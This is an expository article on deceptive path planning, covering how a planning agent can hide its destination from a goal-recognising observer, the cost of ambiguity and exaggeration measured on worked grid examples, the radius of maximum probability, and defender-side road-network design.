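# How much it costs a planning agent to hide its goal

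## How an observer guesses a destination from a route

Deceptive path planning is the study of routes that mislead an observer. An agent (a person, a vehicle or a computer program) has to reach a destination, and the observer tries to work out that destination from the agent's movements. The shortest route might reveal the goal, so the agent could take another route that leaves the observer uncertain. How much further must the agent travel to hide its destination?

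Masters and Sardina, in *Deceptive Path-Planning*, imagine a convoy taking a VIP to one of five places while an opponent waits to learn which one before sending an assassin. Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2021), in *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, mention a delivery drone that hides its destination from possible attackers. In both cases the agent can't make itself invisible, so it can hide its goal only through its choice of moves. What a move reveals depends on how the observer reasons.

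### A map, a start and two goals

A path-planning problem consists of a set of places, the connections between them, a cost for using each connection, a start and a goal. A path is a sequence of connected places, and its cost is the sum of the costs of its connections. The optimal cost from a to b, written optc(a,b), is the lowest cost of any path from a to b. Cost is often distance, but it can also be time or fuel.

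Deception adds a list of possible goals. The real goal is the one the agent will reach. The others are decoy goals, which the observer thinks are possible and the agent may pretend to pursue.

In this example, an agent moves across a grid with no obstacles, one square at a time, up, down, left or right. Each move costs 1, so the optimal cost between two squares is the horizontal distance plus the vertical distance. The agent starts at (0,0). Its real goal is at (10,4), and a decoy is at (10,−4). Each goal is 14 moves from the start, and the goals are 8 moves apart. The observer knows the map, the start and both goals, but not which goal is real.

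### Turning costs into a guess

Goal recognition means inferring an agent's goal from its observed actions. Older programs did this by matching the actions against a hand-written library of plans. Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced the library with ordinary planning software and the assumption that the agent is trying to reach its goal efficiently. Psychologists call a similar idea the principle of rational action. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, cite studies in which infants show surprise when an action makes no sense for its apparent goal.

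An earlier version of the method, from 2009, kept only those goals for which an optimal plan could include the observed actions, so one wasted step could rule out every goal. The 2010 version ranks the goals. For each goal, the observer computes the lowest cost of a plan that includes all the observed actions and subtracts the lowest cost of a plan that leaves out at least one of them. The lower the result, the more likely the goal. In one demonstration, an agent takes a rather inefficient route across an 11-by-11 grid with six possible goals. Three goals lead until step 3, two lead after step 7, and only the true goal leads after step 11. Ramírez and Geffner also tested the method on six kinds of planning problem. When the observer used an optimal planner and saw a tenth of the actions, the true goal was among the top-ranked goals in 75% to 100% of cases, depending on the kind of problem.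 When the observer saw at least half of the actions, the true goal was always among the top-ranked goals.

*Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning*, by Masters and Sardina, showed that the calculation can be simpler for navigation. They first replaced the cost of the lowest-cost plan that deviates from the observations, which is awkward to compute, with the optimal cost from the start to the goal. The two costs are equal unless every optimal route to the goal passes through the observed places.

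Now call the start s and the agent's current position n. The cheapest route to a goal g that agrees with what the observer has seen costs whatever the agent has spent so far, plus optc(n,g). Subtract optc(s,g), and what remains is the detour that the agent would have made if g were its goal. But the amount spent so far is the same whichever goal the observer has in mind, so it cannot change the order of the goals. Leaving it out gives the cost difference:

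cost difference of g at n = optc(n,g) − optc(s,g)

The cost difference is the agent's progress towards g with a minus sign, so a difference of −6 means that the agent is 6 moves closer to g than it was at the start. The observer therefore guesses the goal towards which the agent has made the most progress, which may not be the nearest goal. Suppose that an agent starts at square 0 on a straight road, with goals at squares 3 and 30, and has reached square 5. It is 2 squares from the near goal and 25 from the far one, so it has made a progress of 1 towards the first and 5 towards the second. The observer guesses the far goal, which is sensible because the agent has walked past the near one.

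The last step turns cost differences into probabilities. If the observer has no prior reason to favour any goal, each goal's probability is proportional to

exp(−λ × cost difference)

and dividing by the sum over all the goals makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number λ (lambda) sets how strongly the observer reacts to differences in cost.

Suppose λ is 1 and the agent is at (5,1) on the grid. The real goal is 8 moves away, so its cost difference is 8 − 14 = −6. The decoy is 10 moves away, so its cost difference is 10 − 14 = −4. The weights are exp(6) and exp(4), so after one step off the middle row, the observer gives the real goal a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or about 88%. At (10,0), each goal is 4 moves away and both cost differences are −10, so the observer gives each goal a probability of 50%.

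Dragan and Srinivasa justify the exponential using Bayes' rule. They assume the observer gives each route a probability weight that falls exponentially as its cost rises. The probability of seeing the first part of a route, given a goal, is then the total weight of all routes to that goal that begin this way, divided by the total weight of all routes to it. Summing over every route is hard, so they approximate each sum by the weight of its lowest-cost route, up to a constant. The cost already travelled is the same for every goal, so it cancels, leaving the formula above. They wanted a robot to move so that a human partner could quickly see what it was reaching for, but the same model of the observer can be used to plan deceptive routes.

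Other formulas give different percentages but rank the goals in the same order. Ramírez and Geffner's makes the probability proportional to exp(−x)/(1 + exp(−x)), where x is λ times the cost difference. At (5,1), it gives the real goal 81% if the cost differences are the full detours of 0 and 2 moves. With the shortened cost differences of −6 and −4, it gives barely more than 50%, because the curve is almost flat when x is large and negative. Masters and Sardina saw this flattening in their experiments and corrected it by adding a large constant to every cost difference, which in effect restores the plain exponential.

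### What λ means

An observer with a high λ expects the agent to be efficient and infers a lot from a small detour, while one with a low λ expects a lot of aimless wandering. At (5,1), the observer gives the real goal a probability of 55% with λ = 0.1, 88% with λ = 1 and more than 99% with λ = 3. Changing λ affects how confident the observer is, but the goals stay in the same order of likelihood for every positive λ.

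The right value of λ depends on the scale of the map. In *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, Masters and Sardina (2019) used maps where the cheapest path cost between 200 and 400 on average. On these maps, setting λ to 1 tended to push probabilities to 0 or 1, and setting it to 0.01 gave all goals nearly the same probability, so they used 0.1.

Savas and colleagues use the inverse of λ. They point out that if the observer expects no efficiency at all, every goal stays equally likely whatever the agent does. The agent cannot mislead such an observer, and in their experiments it takes the shortest route.

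### Why the route so far drops out

The formula depends on the agent's start and current position, but not on the path between them. An agent that has zigzagged past several airport gates gets the same probabilities as one that has walked straight to the same spot. This follows from the cancellation above, because the observer compares goals with one another and the cost of the path so far is the same for every goal.

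Since only position counts, the observer can work out its beliefs for every place on the map before the agent arrives. Masters and Sardina call the result a heatmap. On the grid, between the rows of the two goals, the belief in the real goal at height y is 1/(1 + exp(−2λy)), whatever the horizontal position. With λ = 1, the real goal gets 98% anywhere on row 2, 88% on row 1, 50% on row 0 and 12% on row −1. Because the observer ignores how the agent reached its position, odd behaviour earlier in the route doesn't hurt a deceiver, but earlier deception doesn't help it either. Once the agent stands at (5,1), the real goal gets 88%, however long the agent has spent near the decoy.

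The shortcut works only if the observer knows where the agent started and the agent's current position contains everything relevant about its situation. Masters and Sardina give the example of a car with 10 litres of petrol. One goal needs 8 litres and the other needs 12, so the cheapest route to the second goal runs through a petrol station, and the observer has to know how much petrol is in the tank as well as where the car is. The problem is worse outside navigation. In another example, somebody in a kitchen breaks the only glass and then takes milk from the fridge. An observer who looks only at the last action thinks a glass of milk is as likely as a cup of tea, though the full history rules out the glass of milk.

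The simplified formula and the original also rank goals differently in one case. Suppose a passenger boards a London Underground train at Edgware Road and is now at Great Portland Street, and may be going to King's Cross, Moorgate or Liverpool Street, all further along the line. The simplified formula ranks the three equally. The original ranks King's Cross first, because going there the other way round the Circle Line would be the longest detour. Masters and Sardina leave open which ranking is better. The case hardly matters on open ground, and it never arose in their randomly generated problems.

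### The naive observer

The observer described so far is naive, meaning that it assumes the agent is heading efficiently for its goal and does not expect deception. Masters and Sardina acknowledge that assuming a naive observer is a limitation of their work on deceptive paths, but they defend the assumption for first or one-time encounters, where the observer has had no chance to learn the agent's habits.

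This assumption favours the deceiver. Suppose the agent walks to the decoy at (10,−4), does not stop, and turns back up towards (10,4). A human watcher would see at once that the decoy was not the goal. The naive observer, with λ = 1, still gives the decoy a probability of 88% when the agent has climbed back to (10,−1). *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) describes a different observer, which lowers its confidence when the agent's behaviour looks inefficient.

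The model describes people fairly well, within limits. Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 participants online and asked some of them to watch a video of a reaching movement by a dot, a robot or a human, and to stop it as soon as they knew the target. On a scale that rewarded early correct answers, these participants scored 6.75 for movements that the model rated as more revealing and 5.73 for direct movements. Random guessing would have scored 2.5.

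The model's weakness was its cost function, which represents what the observer considers efficient. For the robot arm, participants did not expect the direct reach that the model predicted, and five more people, asked what they expected, each described a different movement. This is less of a problem on a road map, where most people would agree that shorter is better. A second limit, which applies in any setting, is that if the movement becomes strange enough, people stop weighing the listed goals and start to think the robot is broken or doing something else.

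### Ambiguity and exaggeration

An agent can mislead this observer through ambiguity, by making the real goal look no likelier than some other goal, or through exaggeration, by making a decoy look likelier than the real goal. Earlier writers on deception in war, espionage and magic, including Barton Whaley and J. Bowyer Bell, called the first dissimulation, or "hiding the real", and the second simulation, or "showing the false". Masters and Sardina kept these names and defined them exactly in terms of the observer's probabilities. They call a step truthful if the real goal is strictly the likeliest at that point, and deceptive otherwise, so a tie counts as deceptive. The last point on a path where the real goal is tied or less likely than another is the path's last deceptive point.

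Under these definitions, exaggeration always involves ambiguity, because the real goal cannot be the most likely when a decoy is more likely. Savas and colleagues use the word ambiguity more narrowly, to mean keeping all the goals about equally likely. Their agent looks for routes with a low total penalty across positions. At each position, the penalty for exaggeration is 1 plus the probability of the real goal minus that of the most likely decoy. The penalty for ambiguity is the sum of the gaps in probability between every pair of goals, counting each pair twice. With the grid observer's beliefs and λ = 1, these formulas give the following values for three neighbouring squares.

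| Position | Belief in the real goal | Penalty when exaggerating | Penalty when staying ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5,1) | 88% | 1.76 | 1.52 |
| (5,0) | 50% | 1.00 | 0 |
| (5,−1) | 12% | 0.24 | 1.52 |

To exaggerate, an agent should drop below the middle row. To stay ambiguous in the narrow sense, it should keep to that row, because leaning towards the decoy reduces ambiguity as much as leaning towards the true destination. The choice matters to the convoy because successful exaggeration sends the assassin to the wrong place. Successful ambiguity only leaves the opponent to guess where to send the assassin, and with two possible destinations the guess is right half the time.

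## What counts as the cost of deception

On the grid, the agent can stay ambiguous by walking along row 0 to (10,0) and then climbing to the real goal. This takes 14 moves, the fewest possible. To exaggerate, it can step down to row −1, walk along that row and climb from there, which takes 16 moves. It can also go to the decoy before turning back, which takes 22. Measured in extra moves, the cost of hiding the goal is 0, 2 or 8.

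Published figures are harder to compare, because researchers use the word "cost" for several different things.

### Distance, time, arrival, reward and computing

The most common measure is extra distance. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) divides the length of the agent's path by the length of the shortest one, so a result of 1.14 means the agent travelled 14% further than it had to.

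Extra time is a separate quantity wherever speeds vary. Savas and colleagues used real speed data to plan drives through Manhattan and limited the driver's time in minutes. However, their model of the observer assigns the same cost to every action, whether the street is fast or slow. A detour can therefore look wasteful to the observer but add very little time to the drive.

When actions have uncertain outcomes, a detour may also lower the agent's chance of arriving. Savas and colleagues model this with a Markov decision process, in which the agent makes a sequence of choices with uncertain outcomes and each step has a cost or reward. In the main version of their method, the agent must reach its real goal with the highest probability that any plan could achieve, and it looks for the most deceptive behaviour within that limit. For Manhattan, they instead require the driver to have at least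 an 80% chance of arriving within 30 or 40 minutes, so the driver may still be late up to one time in five.

Other researchers measure lost reward, as Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues (2025) do in *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization*. A percentage of reward can't be compared directly with a percentage of distance. Suppose that an agent gets 100 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point for each move. The shortest route takes 14 moves and earns 86 points, while the route through the decoy takes 22 moves and earns 78. The detour makes the trip 57% longer but reduces the reward by 9%. If the goal were worth 1,000 points, the same detour would reduce the reward by less than 1%.

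Computing time differs from the other costs because the agent can spend it before setting out. Masters and Sardina compared two ways of staying hidden for as much of the journey as possible: walking to a decoy first, and searching for the lowest-cost route made up of deceptive steps. The search produced routes with a path cost a third lower on average, but it took about a thousand times as long. They attributed the delay to calculating the observer's beliefs during the search. Preparing a heatmap in advance would remove most of that delay, which makes sense if the agent uses the same map often.

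Some planners minimise a "cost" that includes the deception itself. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) adds two weighted terms, one for reaching the goal and one for misleading the observer, and treats any time budget separately. A low total in such a planner doesn't necessarily mean a short route.

### Two percentages for one detour

In what follows, cost means moves or distance. The extra cost of a plan, as a percentage of the optimum, is

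extra cost = (cost of the plan − optimal cost) / optimal cost

For the three routes on the grid, this gives 0%, 2/14 = 14% and 8/14 = 57%.

Price, Pereira and colleagues (2023), in *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning*, divide the same excess by the cost of the whole plan:

deception cost = (cost of the plan − optimal cost) / cost of the plan

The three routes then have deception costs of 0, 2/16 = 0.125 and 8/22 ≈ 0.36. The deception cost is the share of a route's total cost that comes from deception, while the extra cost compares that same amount with the cost of an honest route.

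The extra cost and the deception cost are close for small detours but diverge as detours grow. A plan that costs twice the optimum has an extra cost of 100% and a deception cost of 0.5. At ten times the optimum, the figures are 900% and 0.9. The deception cost is always below 1, so very wasteful plans all have values close to 1. A deception cost d corresponds to an extra cost of d / (1 − d), so 0.2 becomes 25%.

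Both numbers also depend on the length of the trip. Eight extra moves add 57% to a 14-move trip but only 4% to a 200-move trip, so a low percentage may simply mean the goal was far away.

### Deceiving longer and deceiving further

Judging whether a detour was worth its cost also requires measuring how much deception it produced. Counting the steps up to the last deceptive point can mislead, as an example from Masters and Sardina shows. On one path, the last deceptive point comes at step 312, with 200 steps to go. On another, it comes at step 203, with 10 steps to go. The first agent hides its goal for longer, but its opponent then has 200 steps to act on the correct goal, rather than 10.

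They therefore measure how much of the necessary journey the agent has completed:

path completion at n = optc(start, real goal) − optc(n, real goal)

This measure is the negative of the real goal's cost difference, so wandering does not increase it. Masters and Sardina use it to distinguish deceiving for longer, for example by circling a decoy, from deceiving further, which means getting close to the real goal while that goal is still hidden.

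All three routes on the grid have their last deceptive point at (10,0), where the path completion is 14 − 4 = 10.

| Route | Cost | Extra cost | Deception cost | Moves up to the last deceptive point | Path completion there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along row 0 | 14 | 0% | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Along row −1 | 16 | 14% | 0.125 | 12 | 10 |
| Through the decoy | 22 | 57% | 0.36 | 18 | 10 |

The extra moves let the agent deceive for longer, but no further. They also make the observer more confident in the decoy. With λ = 1, its belief in the decoy rises from 50% on row 0 to more than 99.9% at the decoy's height.

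Whether that is worth two extra moves depends on the opponent. If the assassin sets out as soon as the destination is clear, only the convoy's remaining distance matters, and that is 4 moves on every route. Cao and colleagues report this number directly, as the steps after the last deceptive point. If the assassin instead has to commit after exactly 11 moves, the two extra moves could save the VIP. By then, a convoy that took row 0 has reached (10,1) and the observer favours the real goal, while a convoy on row −1 has reached (10,−1) and the observer still favours the decoy.

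Time spent hidden is a poor objective if nothing limits it. An agent that walked ten times around a block of four squares next to the decoy would add 40 moves without getting closer to its goal. Savas and colleagues faced a similar problem. Their penalty for ambiguity is zero on row 0, so an agent could pace there forever without adding to its total penalty. To prevent this, they first find the lowest possible total penalty and then choose the quickest behaviour that achieves it.

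Path completion also has a weakness, because it ignores everything before the last deceptive point. If the agent walks along row 1, steps down to (10,0) and then climbs to the goal, the route still takes 16 moves and the path completion at the last deceptive point is still 10, even though the observer favours the real goal at every square on row 1. Masters and Sardina call such a path weakly deceptive. A strongly deceptive path has no truthful step before its last deceptive point. They also define a path's density as 1 divided by its number of truthful steps, which gives 1/4 for the route along row −1 and 1/15 for the route along row 1.

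### The deception score

Price and colleagues measure deception without modelling the observer's beliefs at all. They call an action truthful if some optimal plan from the agent's current position to the real goal begins with that action. Any other action is deceptive. This spares the planner from having to know which method of goal recognition its opponent uses. They then define two more quantities:

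deceptive quantity = number of deceptive actions / number of all actions

deception score = deceptive quantity / deception cost

The score is meant to measure how much deception the agent gets for the extra cost of its plan. A plan that costs no more than the optimum gets a score of 0 by definition.

On the row −1 route, only the first step down is deceptive. From (0,−1), walking right follows a shortest route to the real goal, so the next ten moves are truthful. The naive observer still gives the decoy a probability of 88% throughout those moves. The deceptive quantity is 1/16, the deception cost is 2/16, and the score is 0.5. The route through the decoy has four deceptive actions, one for each step down. Its deceptive quantity is 4/22, its deception cost is 8/22, and its score is also 0.5.

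Every deceptive route on this grid gets the same score. Each move takes the agent either one step closer to the real goal or one step further away. A move away is deceptive, and it adds exactly two moves to the trip, the move itself and another to make up the lost ground. A route of N moves with k deceptive actions therefore has a deceptive quantity of k/N and a deception cost of 2k/N, so the ratio of quantity to cost is always 1/2. This holds even when the grid has walls, because two neighbouring squares can never be equally far from the goal. If the squares are coloured like a chessboard, every move changes the colour, so the distances to the goal from two neighbouring squares can't both be even or both be odd.

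So the score can't rank deceptive routes on such a map, and in Price and colleagues' experiments its average on grid problems never rose above 0.50. It varies more in other kinds of task. If every action costs 1, the length of the plan cancels out and the score is the number of deceptive actions per extra step. For example, picking up a key that the real goal doesn't require takes one step but may leave the agent no further from its goal, in which case it adds one step to the plan instead of two.

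A plan can score higher than another while containing less deception. Price and colleagues compare several plans for a robot that has to collect keys and open padlocks, where the optimal plan takes 24 steps. One plan takes 48 steps, includes 14 deceptive actions and scores 0.58. Another takes 30 steps, includes 4 deceptive actions and scores 0.67. The second plan adds fewer steps for each deceptive action, but only 13% of its actions are deceptive, against 29% in the longer plan.

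A more basic problem is that an inefficient move may not mislead anyone. Suppose the agent climbs to row 5, one row above the real goal, walks along it and steps down at the end. This route takes 16 moves, one of them deceptive, so it has the same deceptive quantity, deception cost and score as the row −1 route. Yet the naive observer assigns the real goal a probability above 99.9% all along row 5.

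### Is ambiguity deception?

The route along row 0 has no deceptive actions by Price and colleagues' definition, because each of its moves begins a shortest route to the real goal. By Masters and Sardina's definition, it is deceptive as far as (10,0), because a tie between the goals counts. One definition makes the route a free deception and the other makes it an honest trip. (Peta Masters co-wrote both papers.)

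Price and colleagues define a deceptive action as one that could not come next in any optimal plan, so under their definition deception always adds to the cost. Whether an agent can deceive at no extra cost therefore depends partly on the definition of deception.

Their argument is that an observer who thinks the goal is one of two places, and is right, hasn't been deceived. This fits the definition in *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of AI systems that mislead people, which requires the systematic production of false beliefs. An observer who watches the agent on row 0 and gives each goal 50% is uncertain, but believes nothing false. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, use a separate word, obfuscation, for hiding an intention without necessarily misleading anyone about it. They add that a deceptive plan always obfuscates. (They also use the names simulation and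 dissimulation the opposite way round from Masters and Sardina.)

Researchers who count ambiguity as deception tend to start from the agent's aim of keeping a secret. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) notes that in planning research, deception has become almost synonymous with protecting privacy. Kim and colleagues are harder to classify. They argue that making an adversary uncertain may not be enough, since someone who can't tell exactly when a house is empty may still guess well enough to cause harm. But one of their three kinds of deception, which they call equivocal, makes the adversary consider the real goals and a set of false ones equally likely. Row 0 of the grid would fit that description.

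Ambiguity also has an advantage that doesn't show up against a naive observer. The first ten moves along row 0 are equally suitable whichever goal is real, so even an opponent who knows how the agent plans learns nothing from them. But if the agent always leans away from its real goal, an opponent who knows this can work out the destination from the first step onto row −1.

Tests with goal-recognition programs suggest that the distinction between keeping several goals open and pretending to pursue a decoy matters, though both make the true goal harder to recognize. In *Mitigating Deception and Interference in Online Goal Recognition Systems*, Serina, Chiari and colleagues adapted two of Price and colleagues' strategies and called both deception. On ordinary plans, one program ranked the true goal first after 43.6% of the observed actions. This share fell by about a third, to 28.8%, when the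 agent first went to a state close to several goals, and to 11.1% when it first completed a decoy goal.

Even plans with no deceptive actions can hide a goal. Price and colleagues ran a goal recognition program on optimal plans for their grid problems, and it failed to rank the real goal first for 72% of the plan on average. A second program, which also used information about the steps each goal requires, failed for 31%. All of these plans have a deception score of 0. That score therefore shows that the agent wasted no moves, but an observer may still be unable to identify its goal.

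## When hiding the goal is free and when it must cost something

On all three routes across the grid, the agent can hide its goal only as far as (10,0), and only the route that merely keeps the goals tied has no extra cost. The distances between the start and the goals explain these results and show on which other maps an agent can hide its goal at no extra cost.

### The radius of maximum probability

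A path's last deceptive point is the last position where the real goal is not strictly the likeliest. If the observer initially gives every goal the same probability, every path has such a point, because all the cost differences are zero at the start and the goals tie. If the agent's first step permanently reveals the goal, the last deceptive point is the start.

Masters and Sardina use the radius of maximum probability to limit how close this point can be to the real goal. This radius is the distance from a goal within which that goal is strictly the likeliest at every position. No deceptive position can lie inside the real goal's radius, so the observer favours the right goal by the time any agent enters it.

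To calculate the radius, let a be the optimal cost from the start to the real goal, b the optimal cost from the start to the decoy, and c the optimal cost between the two goals. Now imagine moving from the real goal towards the decoy along a shortest route. Near the real goal, the observer favours the real goal, but further along there is a point where the two goals tie. Call the cost from the real goal to that point β (beta). The decoy is then c − β away, and a tie means that the two cost differences are equal:

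β − a = (c − β) − b

Solving for β gives

β = (c + a − b) / 2

No tie can be closer to the real goal than β, even off the route between the goals. Suppose the agent is at a distance r from the real goal and the decoy looks at least as likely. Going from the real goal to the agent and then to the decoy must cost at least c, so the decoy is at least c − r from the agent. The decoy's cost difference is then at least c − r − b. For the decoy to look at least as likely, its cost difference can't be more than the real goal's, which is r − a. So c − r − b ≤ r − a, which rearranges to r ≥ (c + a − b)/2 = β.

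On the grid, a and b are both 14 and c is 8, so β is 4. The agent can therefore get at most 14 − 4 = 10 moves closer to the real goal while staying ambiguous, and the route along row 0 does so in the first 10 of its 14 moves. Of the 16 squares exactly 4 moves from the real goal, only (10,0) is deceptive, so the agent has to aim for that one. Squares outside the 4-move radius can also reveal the goal. At (0,1), which is 13 moves from the real goal, the observer with λ = 1 already gives that goal a probability of 88%.

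An agent can make at most a − β = (a + b − c)/2 units of progress towards its goal while still hiding it. Swapping the two goals doesn't change this number. In an example from Masters and Sardina, the goals are 8 and 11 from the start and 9 apart. The near goal has a radius of 3 and the far one a radius of 6, so the agent can make at most 5 units of progress towards whichever is real before the observer favours it.

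Airport guards protecting one gate can concentrate on the area within its radius, where anybody they see is most likely to be heading for that gate. With five possible destinations, they need only nine shortest-route calculations to find the radius of one gate, or 15 to find all five. According to *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, deception stops being worthwhile once the agent is inside the radius, so it should then go straight to its goal.

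### Several decoys, and maps with gaps

If there are several decoys, the agent calculates β for each and takes the smallest value, because one rival goal is enough to keep a position deceptive. Since a is the same for every decoy, the best one has the lowest c − b, which favours decoys close to the real goal but far from the start. The decoy nearest the real goal is therefore not always the best. For example, a decoy at (8,0) would be 6 moves from the real goal, closer than the one at (10,−4), but because it is only 8 moves from the start, its β is 6, compared with 4 for the decoy at (10,−4).

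On many maps the formula gives only a lower bound on the radius, because there may be no place at exactly the distance where the goals should tie. On a railway, for instance, the tie might fall between two stations. Masters and Sardina also give an example on a grid with diagonal moves, where β is 3.53, but one of the shortest routes between the goals has squares at distances of 3.41 and 4.82 from the real goal and none in between. The formula guarantees that no deceptive square is closer than 3.53, but the nearest one is a little further out, so the observer recognises the goal slightly earlier than β would imply.

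This can't happen on a grid without diagonal moves if every move costs 1, even if there are walls. A round trip from the start through both goals always takes an even number of moves. So a + b + c is even, β is a whole number, and any shortest route between the goals has a square at exactly that distance.

### From the grid to an open field

β shows where deception must end, but not how much deceiving up to that point adds to the path cost. On the grid, it adds nothing because (10,0) lies on a shortest route to each goal. Until the agent reaches that point, every move brings it equally close to both. Masters and Sardina point out more generally that a deceptive path need not be longer than necessary, since it may be an optimal path to several goals.

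With one decoy and no obstacles, a grid without diagonal moves always has such a square. Its column is the middle value of the columns of the start, the real goal and the decoy, and its row is the middle value of their rows. Here the columns are 0, 10 and 10 and the rows are 0, 4 and −4, so the square is (10,0). A shortest route between any two of the three places can pass through this square, so the agent can reach the edge of the radius without a detour.

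Whether the agent can hide its goal without extra cost therefore depends partly on how it is allowed to move. Suppose it can also move diagonally, at a cost of about 1.41 per move. The shortest route now costs 11.7, because the agent can climb while moving right. It can still walk along row 0 as far as (6,0) at no extra cost, but staying on that row any longer means giving up diagonal moves that would have shortened the trip. In an open field, where the agent can walk in any direction, the shortest route is a straight line to the goal. The goals tie only along the middle line, so walking along that line makes the trip longer.

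| Allowed moves | Shortest route | Cheapest route by way of (10,0) | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up, down, left and right | 14 | 14 | 0% |
| Those four and diagonals | 11.7 | 14 | 20% |
| Any direction | 10.8 | 14 | 30% |

In all three cases β is 4, assuming that the observer knows which moves are possible.

In an open field with two equally distant goals, how far the agent can get without revealing its goal, and how much distance this adds, depend on the angle between the goals as seen from the start. If they are 10 degrees apart, the agent can get 91% of the way to the real goal before the observer favours that goal, and its path is 8% longer than the direct one. If they are 90 degrees apart, it can get only 29% of the way, and its path is 41% longer.

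### The price of making the decoy look likelier

Ambiguity can therefore add no cost on a suitable map, but exaggeration adds some on every map if the observer starts with equal probabilities. A short calculation gives the minimum extra cost of exaggeration.

The odds of the decoy are its probability divided by that of the real goal. For the exponential observer, the natural logarithm of these odds (the log-odds) is λ times the gap between the two cost differences:

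log-odds of the decoy at n = λ × [(optc(n, real goal) − a) − (optc(n, decoy) − b)]

Going from the start to the decoy by way of n can't be cheaper than the cheapest route to the decoy. This is the triangle inequality:

b ≤ optc(start, n) + optc(n, decoy)

It follows that b − optc(n, decoy) is at most optc(start, n). Putting this into the expression for the log-odds gives

log-odds of the decoy at n ≤ λ × [optc(start, n) + optc(n, real goal) − a]

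The part in square brackets is the cost of the cheapest route to the real goal through n, minus the optimal cost. This is the number of extra moves needed to pass through n. The log-odds of the decoy can never exceed λ times that number.

On a route with no extra cost, the log-odds are therefore at most zero, so the decoy can look as likely as the real goal but not more likely. This holds for any observer who ranks the goals by cost difference, including one who uses Ramírez and Geffner's formula instead of the exponential one.

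The agent can reach the limit on the grid. Suppose it steps down m rows, where m is between 1 and 4, walks along row −m and then climbs to the real goal. This takes 2m extra moves. Anywhere on that row between columns 0 and 10, the gap between the cost differences is also 2m, so with λ = 1 the odds in favor of the decoy are exp(2m) to 1. Two extra moves give odds of about 7 to 1, or an 88% probability for the decoy, and four give about 55 to 1, or 98%.

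The agent gets the full effect because each of these squares lies on a shortest route to the decoy. The agent can also waste the same two moves, as it does on the route along row 5, where the observer becomes almost certain of the real goal.

The inequality also implies that, with one decoy, raising the decoy's probability to p takes at least ln(p/(1 − p))/λ extra moves. For 90% with λ = 1, that is 2.2 moves, which means four in practice because extra moves on this grid come in pairs. With λ = 0.1 it would be 22 moves, but no route on this map can bring that observer to 90%. By the triangle inequality, no position can be more than c closer to the decoy than to the real goal, so the log-odds can't exceed λ × (c + b − a), which is 8λ here. The agent reaches this maximum by standing on the decoy, where an observer with λ = 0.1 assigns the decoy a probability of only 69%.

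These limits apply to how strongly the observer believes in the decoy, not to how long the belief lasts. A path along row −1 takes two extra moves and keeps the observer's belief in the decoy at 88% on all 11 squares from (0,−1) to (10,−1).

### Goals on opposite sides of the start

How close the agent can get to its goal while still hiding it depends on where the goals are. Suppose the real goal is at (10,0) and the decoy at (−10,0), with the start still at (0,0). Then a and b are 10 and c is 20, so β = (20 + 10 − 10)/2 = 10. The radius of maximum probability reaches back to the start, so the agent can't get any closer to its goal while hiding it.

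The agent still needs at least two extra moves to make an observer believe it is heading for the decoy. A step to the left gives the decoy a probability of 88% with λ = 1, and the agent then has to step back. But the belief lasts for only one square. On the way back, the agent passes through the start, where the goals tie, and its next step to the right reveals the real goal with 9 moves still to go. Each further step towards the decoy adds another two moves. Walking up or down column 0 keeps the goals tied, but each step away from the start also adds two moves.

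If the agent goes all the way to the decoy and back, the trip takes 30 moves instead of 10, making it 200% longer. Its last deceptive point is the start, which it passes on its way back, and the path completion there is 0. Masters and Sardina describe the same layout and note that the observer's guess switches to one goal or the other as soon as the agent commits to a direction. The convoy therefore still has 10 moves to go at the last point where the observer is unsure of its destination, compared with 4 on the original map.

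The opposite happens when the goals are in a line. If the real goal is at (10,4) and the decoy is two squares beyond it at (10,6), β is (2 + 14 − 16)/2 = 0. The agent can take a shortest route and remain ambiguous all the way, because it could still be heading for (10,6). The observer learns the truth only when the agent stops. (Masters and Sardina assume, in defining a path's last deceptive point, that the observer looks once more and sees that the agent hasn't moved.) If (10,6) is the real goal instead, β is 2, and the agent reveals its goal by walking past (10,4).

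### Obstacles, roads and one-way streets

Obstacles change the result by changing the optimal costs. The radius is a distance along routes the agent can take, so a place just behind a forest may be close to the goal on the map but well outside the goal's radius.

Obstacles can also force the agent to take a detour to reach the edge of the radius. Suppose a solid block fills columns 1 to 9 of the original grid, from row −3 to row 3, so the agent has to go above or below it instead of along row 0. Both goals are still 14 moves from the start and 8 from each other, so β is still 4 and the goals still tie at (10,0). If the agent goes above the block, its first step reveals the real goal, and it reaches that goal before it could get to (10,0). To stay hidden until (10,0), it has to go below the block and through the decoy, which makes the full path 22 moves. The block therefore raises the extra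 path length needed to stay hidden until (10,0) from 0% to 57%.

Dey, Ruggerio and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing a Model-Agnostic Measure of Graph Counterdeceptiveness via Reattachment*, take the defender's side and try to design a road network in which an intruder's target becomes obvious as early as possible, within a limit on total road length. In their opening example, the shortest route reveals the target at once, while a longer one hides it until a later junction. They define the last deceptive point more strictly, as the last junction from which the intruder could still reach another target. Past that junction, the observer is certain of the target rather than merely favouring it, and the designers don't have to assume anything about how the observer forms beliefs.

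Dey and colleagues prove that at least one of the best possible networks is always a tree, in which roads fork but never rejoin and each target is at the end of a branch. On a tree with two-way roads, the hidden progress in Masters and Sardina's formula, (a + b − c)/2, is the length of road that the routes to the two goals share, and β is the distance from the fork to the real goal. An agent's goal stays ambiguous until the last fork without the agent travelling any extra distance, whether or not it is trying to hide the goal. To mislead the observer after that, it has to drive down the wrong branch and come back, covering each stretch twice. The defender would therefore like the forks to be far from the targets. In tests on random grids and an airport layout, their method increased the shortest distance from a last fork to its target by up to 40 times, compared with the best starting tree.

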